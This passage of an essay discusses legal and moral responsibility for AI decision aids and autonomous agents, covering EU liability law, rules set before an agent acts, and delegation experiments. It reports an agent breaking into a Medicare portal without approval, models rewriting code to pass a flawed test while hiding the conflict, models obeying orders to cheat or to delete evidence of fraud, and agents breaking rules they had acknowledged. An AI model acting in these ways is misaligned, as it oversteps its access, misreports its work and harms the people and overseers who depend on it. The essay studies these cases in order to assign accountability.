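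Defendants can still argue that someone else was at fault. A California hospital that can no longer blame its software has more reason to blame the doctor who followed it. The law could therefore strengthen a moral crumple zone unless juries hear how little time or information the doctor had. She would be wise to keep a record of what the system showed her and what she asked about it.

### Product liability in the European Union

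The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It gave member states until 9 December 2026 to change their laws, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers older products.

An injured person must prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the company presented the product and how people could be expected to use it. A decision aid could therefore be defective if its maker presented past hours of care as a measure of need.

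Several provisions would help the man with pressure sores. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury, so breaches of the AI Act's oversight requirements may matter once those requirements apply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, he may need to show only that a defect or its causal role is likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence.

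The directive also prevents a developer from paying the victim less because a third party contributed to the injury. Had a rule like this governed the Florida crash, Tesla would have owed the bystanders the full $129 million in compensation, not 33% of it, and it would have been up to Tesla to recover any share from McGee. Under the directive, blaming the home-care reviewer would not reduce what the developer owes the injured man, although the developer might still seek a contribution from her employer under national law.

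The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination by itself. Someone denied a loan because of a biased score would have to use other laws. If Robodebt had been a European scheme, most of its victims would have had to do the same, except those who could prove that a false debt had made them ill.

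For those claims, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have applied when a person had to prove fault, for instance that a bank or agency had used a system carelessly. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

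The withdrawal leaves Europeans better able to sue a developer over an injury than a deployer over a bad decision. An agency that uses a decision aid and gives one reviewer 90 files a day is liable as a manufacturer only if it built the aid or substantially modified it. Someone who loses money because of that workload must rely on national law, and in many countries must prove, as an outsider, what happened inside the agency.

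## Who is responsible when the system acts without asking?

A home-care reviewer who signs a bad award can at least see it before she signs. An AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by planning and carrying out many steps itself, may never show anyone its decisions. If the home-care agency gave an agent the whole job, the agent could read an application, set the hours, book a carer and write to the applicant before any human knew the application existed, so nobody would have a recommendation to refuse.

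The person who assigns the task also writes part of the objective. Joan inherited a target the developer had chosen, but someone who tells an agent to "keep my calendar free for important things" has set a target herself and left the agent to work out what counts as important. If the agent gets this wrong, she is partly responsible for the misspecified objective. She has less excuse than Joan for not knowing the system's objective, but less chance of catching its mistakes one by one.

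### Rules in advance

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine the head of a research group whose agent manages her professional correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines minor requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Over a week, each meeting refusal is reasonable on its own, because the slot is taken or the topic is peripheral. But students tend to ask at short notice, so the agent disproportionately turns down students who want supervision. It also forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, each time for a reason that looks good enough.

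If she approved every message, she would lose most of the benefit of having an agent. If she only looked at overall patterns afterwards, the manuscript would already be in circulation. Baum and colleagues therefore want her to exercise much of her control before the agent starts, by writing what they call a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content:

- the purposes of the task, and which comes first when they conflict
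- limits on what the agent may do, such as which documents it may send to whom
- considerations for cases that no rule settles, such as her duty to her students
- escalation conditions, under which the agent must stop and hand the matter back to her

Suppose that in her first agenda she tells the agent to protect her writing time, keep confidential documents inside the group and ask her about any request from a journalist. On Tuesday a journalist writes, and the agent asks her. On Friday she reads a summary of the week and finds that it declined nine of 12 students but only two of 15 collaborators. She had never written down that students come first, because a human assistant would have picked that up from working with her. She adds this priority, along with a requirement to ask her before declining the same student twice. The next week's summary shows whether the change worked. Baum and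 colleagues call this cycle a spiral, since each version of the agenda should cover cases that the last one missed.

She found the problem only because the summary grouped refusals by who had asked. A summary grouped by subject might have looked fine, much as the hospital algorithm looked fine until somebody compared patients of different races. The students would have noticed sooner than she did, so she should give them a way to complain without going through the agent.

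### Four failures

Baum and colleagues identify four places where this kind of oversight can fail and say who is responsible for each failure. The "provider" is the developer, as in the AI Act.

| Failure | What it could look like here | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | She never mentions her duty to her students | The group leader |
| Translation | She mentions it, but the software reduces it to a rule about emails containing the word "thesis" | The provider |
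| Compliance | The software holds the right rule, and the agent breaks it | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody checks the week's refusals against the agenda | The group leader, or the provider if its records are unreadable |

The line between specification and compliance is harder to draw than the table suggests. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested twelve models on tasks such as buying supplies under an environmental regulation. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the rule it went on to break, which looks like a clear failure of compliance. But the wording also mattered, since most models always complied when the rule used the word "requires" and they had no incentive to break it. A provider could therefore tell the group leader that she should have worded her rule more firmly. She could reply that a product sold to follow instructions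 ought to follow the rule she wrote.

Inspection is unreliable if it depends on the agent's own reports. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks that they could not complete honestly because a test contradicted the task. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote its solution to pass the bad test in 103 of 120 runs, and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 19 of those. It had never chosen a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas, so asking it beforehand would not have revealed the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs between them, and reported the contradiction in 238. Because agents can differ this much, choosing the agent is one of the precautions that a principal (the person or organisation that assigns the task) can fairly be held responsible for.

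### Answering without fault

Suppose the group leader writes a good agenda and reads the records every week, and the agent still exposes a colleague's confidential draft through an exchange nobody could have predicted. She didn't know this would happen and couldn't have prevented it, so on most accounts she is not to blame. If the provider did nothing wrong either, this looks like a responsibility gap.

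Baum and colleagues argue that she must answer for the leak anyway. They call this strict moral answerability, a term from earlier work by Kiener, and "strict" has its legal meaning of not depending on fault. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Her role obliges her to guard against certain harms, including leaks of confidential work.
2. Once she hands her correspondence to an agent, guarding against those harms consists in setting, checking and revising the agent's rules.
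3. What a person must answer for afterwards depends on what she had a duty to guard against beforehand.
4. So she must answer for the leak, even if she took every reasonable precaution.

The person who must answer for the agent's actions can justify what happened, or admit that the agenda was inadequate and offer an excuse. She can also deny that the agent caused the harm, or show that her role didn't require her to prevent it. Blame is appropriate only if she has no good answer. She owes an answer to the people whose interests the agenda should have protected, even if she can't reconstruct why the agent acted as it did.

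The philosopher David Shoemaker would reject the fourth step. He holds that a person is answerable for an act only if she had an opportunity in the situation to respond to the reasons against it, and nobody has that opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that she had an earlier opportunity, because she could have taken precautions against leaks in general, and taking them is already a way of responding to the reasons against leaks.

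This reply shows that she had some relevant control, but a critic could say that she used it well and has nothing left to answer for. A more practical argument may be better. The colleague whose draft leaked cannot know whether anyone was careless until somebody explains what happened. If only people at fault owed explanations, he would have to prove fault before he could ask for an explanation. That is a good reason to make the group leader explain, though it more strongly supports a duty to explain than any deeper kind of moral responsibility.

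The provider may also have to answer for the same leak. Baum and colleagues hold that each party is then fully answerable, and reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed amount to be divided between them. Bartling and Fischbacher's shares of responsibility are better suited to deciding how much to punish each person. Two people can both owe a full explanation, but it makes less sense for each to pay the full damages and recover nothing from the other.

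One objection concerns moral luck. Two group leaders might write identical agendas, but only one of their agents might encounter a case that both agendas missed. Baum and colleagues reply that both leaders are equally answerable for whatever falls within their roles, and that the unlucky one can still offer the excuse that nobody could have expected her to foresee the case. They accept that some luck remains and regard it as part of holding a role. In practice, only the unlucky leader will have to explain herself, because nobody asks for an explanation when nothing has gone wrong. This seems tolerable if she only has to explain herself and chose to delegate because it saved her time. It would be much less tolerable if her employer had made her use the agent.

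Another objection is that agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control. A manager could file a new agenda every month and never read what the agent did. Baum and colleagues concede that their account cannot prevent this. They claim only that it makes the pretence easier to identify, since a real agenda gives reasons and a real inspection compares the agent's conduct with them. But someone has to examine the records, and the people harmed may lack the standing to demand them or the money to study them. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that institutions would have to provide both, and give the principal enough time to do the work. They think nobody should yet deploy a high-risk agent that cannot be overseen in this way.

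### What is lost with a person who might refuse

A human assistant can refuse to carry out an instruction. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a machine takes the assistant's place.

In the first experiment, 597 people in the United States watched ten die rolls on a screen. They earned one cent for each point reported, so anyone who claimed ten sixes got 60 cents instead of the 35 that the real rolls were worth. Some people reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a simple program to report them.

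| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment let people choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were very similar. People seem to have cheated more when they didn't have to spell out the lie. To cheat, someone writing rules had to tell the program to report, say, a two as a six, while someone with a dial could turn it towards profit and leave the details to the program. The 15% figure exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the dial had seven settings and only the most accurate one counted as honest. But the main results held when Köbis and colleagues compared the size of the reported numbers instead.

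A manager who tells an agent to "reduce spending on home care" is using something like the dial. She can get unlawfully low awards without asking for them, and may sincerely say afterwards that she didn't know how the agent made the savings. Not knowing is a poor excuse if she chose a vague instruction to avoid finding out.

Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. In the die-roll task, they found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a separate tax game, where players owed 35% of their earnings to the Red Cross, the difference was small. On average, people intended machine agents to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%.

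Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Machine agents carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die-roll task, where GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time.

If 100 managers gave such an instruction to human assistants, between 60 and 75 would fail to get exactly what they asked for. At the die-roll rate, only about five would fail with a machine. Human refusals would probably be less common in real offices, because the participants could lose only a payment from an online study, while Omar would lose his job. Even so, replacing staff with agents could remove a check that managers never designed or wrote into procedures. A clerk who refuses also makes the manager explain the instruction to somebody. A manager whose agent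 obeys does not have to explain it, although Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence.

A human is a much less useful check when the wrong is hidden. The participants knew that reporting a false number was a lie, but Joan would have awarded the ten hours as readily as a machine would have.

Warnings made the models more honest. The most effective one was an explicit ban on the particular kind of cheating, added to the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about fairness and integrity did less. Someone therefore has to foresee the specific wrong and write it down, and the group leader has the same difficulty with her agenda.

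These models are old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. Some related tests suggest that compliance now varies widely. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) instructed agents to suppress evidence of fraud and violence to protect a company. Google's Gemini 2.5 did so in eight out of ten runs, Gemini 3 Pro in nine out of ten, Kimi K2 Thinking in half, and GLM 4.7 in all of them. An average across models would be little help in predicting whether a particular product would refuse.

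It is also unclear how readily a machine should refuse orders. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) found that seven of twelve models followed nearly all user instructions, which made them easy both to stop and to exploit. A model that is more likely to refuse a dishonest order may also be more likely to refuse an order to stop. A model that misjudges when to refuse may make the same mistake everywhere people use it, whereas a human clerk's mistake affects one desk.

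### Approving 97 requests in every 100

Developers can restore some opportunity to refuse by making an agent ask permission before it acts. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask before running a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier company figure of 93%.

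A high approval rate doesn't show that people have stopped paying attention. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a user who makes no mistakes will approve 97% of all requests. A careless user who rejects three harmless requests and approves the three dangerous ones will have the same rate. As with overrides of a decision aid, the rate means little unless someone knows which requests were dangerous.

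Anthropic tested this by having a research company plant one clearly dangerous request in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. These results are far better evidence of inattention than the 97%, but they may overstate the problem, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also published the figures to support its decision to replace most permission requests with an automated check, so independent measurements would be more convincing.

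Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of the plan rejections may be requests for a small change, but people still seem to engage more with one question about what the agent intends to do than with the fiftieth question about a command. A wrong objective is also more likely to show in a plan, because a command to delete a file can look the same whether or not the plan behind it makes sense. Both points favour giving people control before the agent acts, as Baum and colleagues propose.

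A user who approves a harmful command after reading 80 harmless ones has some responsibility for it, but a company that knows its testers missed six out of seven harmful commands cannot treat that approval as proof of informed consent. Users who switch off approval requests are responsible for what follows because of that choice, provided they had some idea what the agent might do. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

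### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without any person's approval. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had the task of researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it found a way into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

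The harm seems to have been small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence that it accessed patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

OpenAI also said that its models "took actions we did not intend". This may well be true, and it matters for blame, but an explanation would also have to cover what people at the company did. OpenAI built the agent and gave it the task, so it has to answer for all four kinds of failure. An outsider would need to see the instructions to know whether nobody told the agent to stop when a website denied it access, which would be a fault in the specification, or whether the agent failed to comply. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the portal had clearly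 been telling the agent "no". A human research assistant facing the same obstacle would probably have gone back to her supervisor, and an escalation condition could have required the agent to do the same.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of runs. The company took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. People, not agents, were responsible for that second delay. Australian staff did not look at the email until almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office learned of it only after nine days. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed the breach.

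Strict answerability fits this case fairly well, because OpenAI could have taken precautions before it let the agent onto the internet, whether or not anyone could have predicted this particular break-in. But Baum and colleagues developed their account for a single human principal and say it needs more work before it can cover an institution. A company can issue a statement without any of its staff having to explain a decision. The company could avoid this by naming someone before each large run who will have to account for it, as offshore operators must name the person with ultimate authority over the work. The Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV reports in *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged problems with protocols when he spoke to Albanese. That acknowledgement does not explain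 the problems.

Australia had no body that could require more. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent had broken no current law and that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty. Companies could decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report break-ins by their agents, according to the Czech magazine Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

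In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident, and it plans to introduce legislation in 2027. A new regulator would be able to test models and impose penalties. Developers would have to report incidents within a fixed time, and those that reported promptly could expect some protection from penalties. The government will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a model does harm and its company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they didn't know the computer was dangerous.

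The two proposals separate answerability from blame, much as Baum and colleagues do. A company would have to report a break-in even if it had taken every reasonable precaution, but it would commit the offence only if it had failed to do so. The length of the reporting period is still undecided. If the period starts when a company discovers an incident, the requirement could have shortened the 29 days that OpenAI took to send its email, but not the preceding 54 days, when OpenAI had records of its agent's actions but had not yet found the break-in in them.
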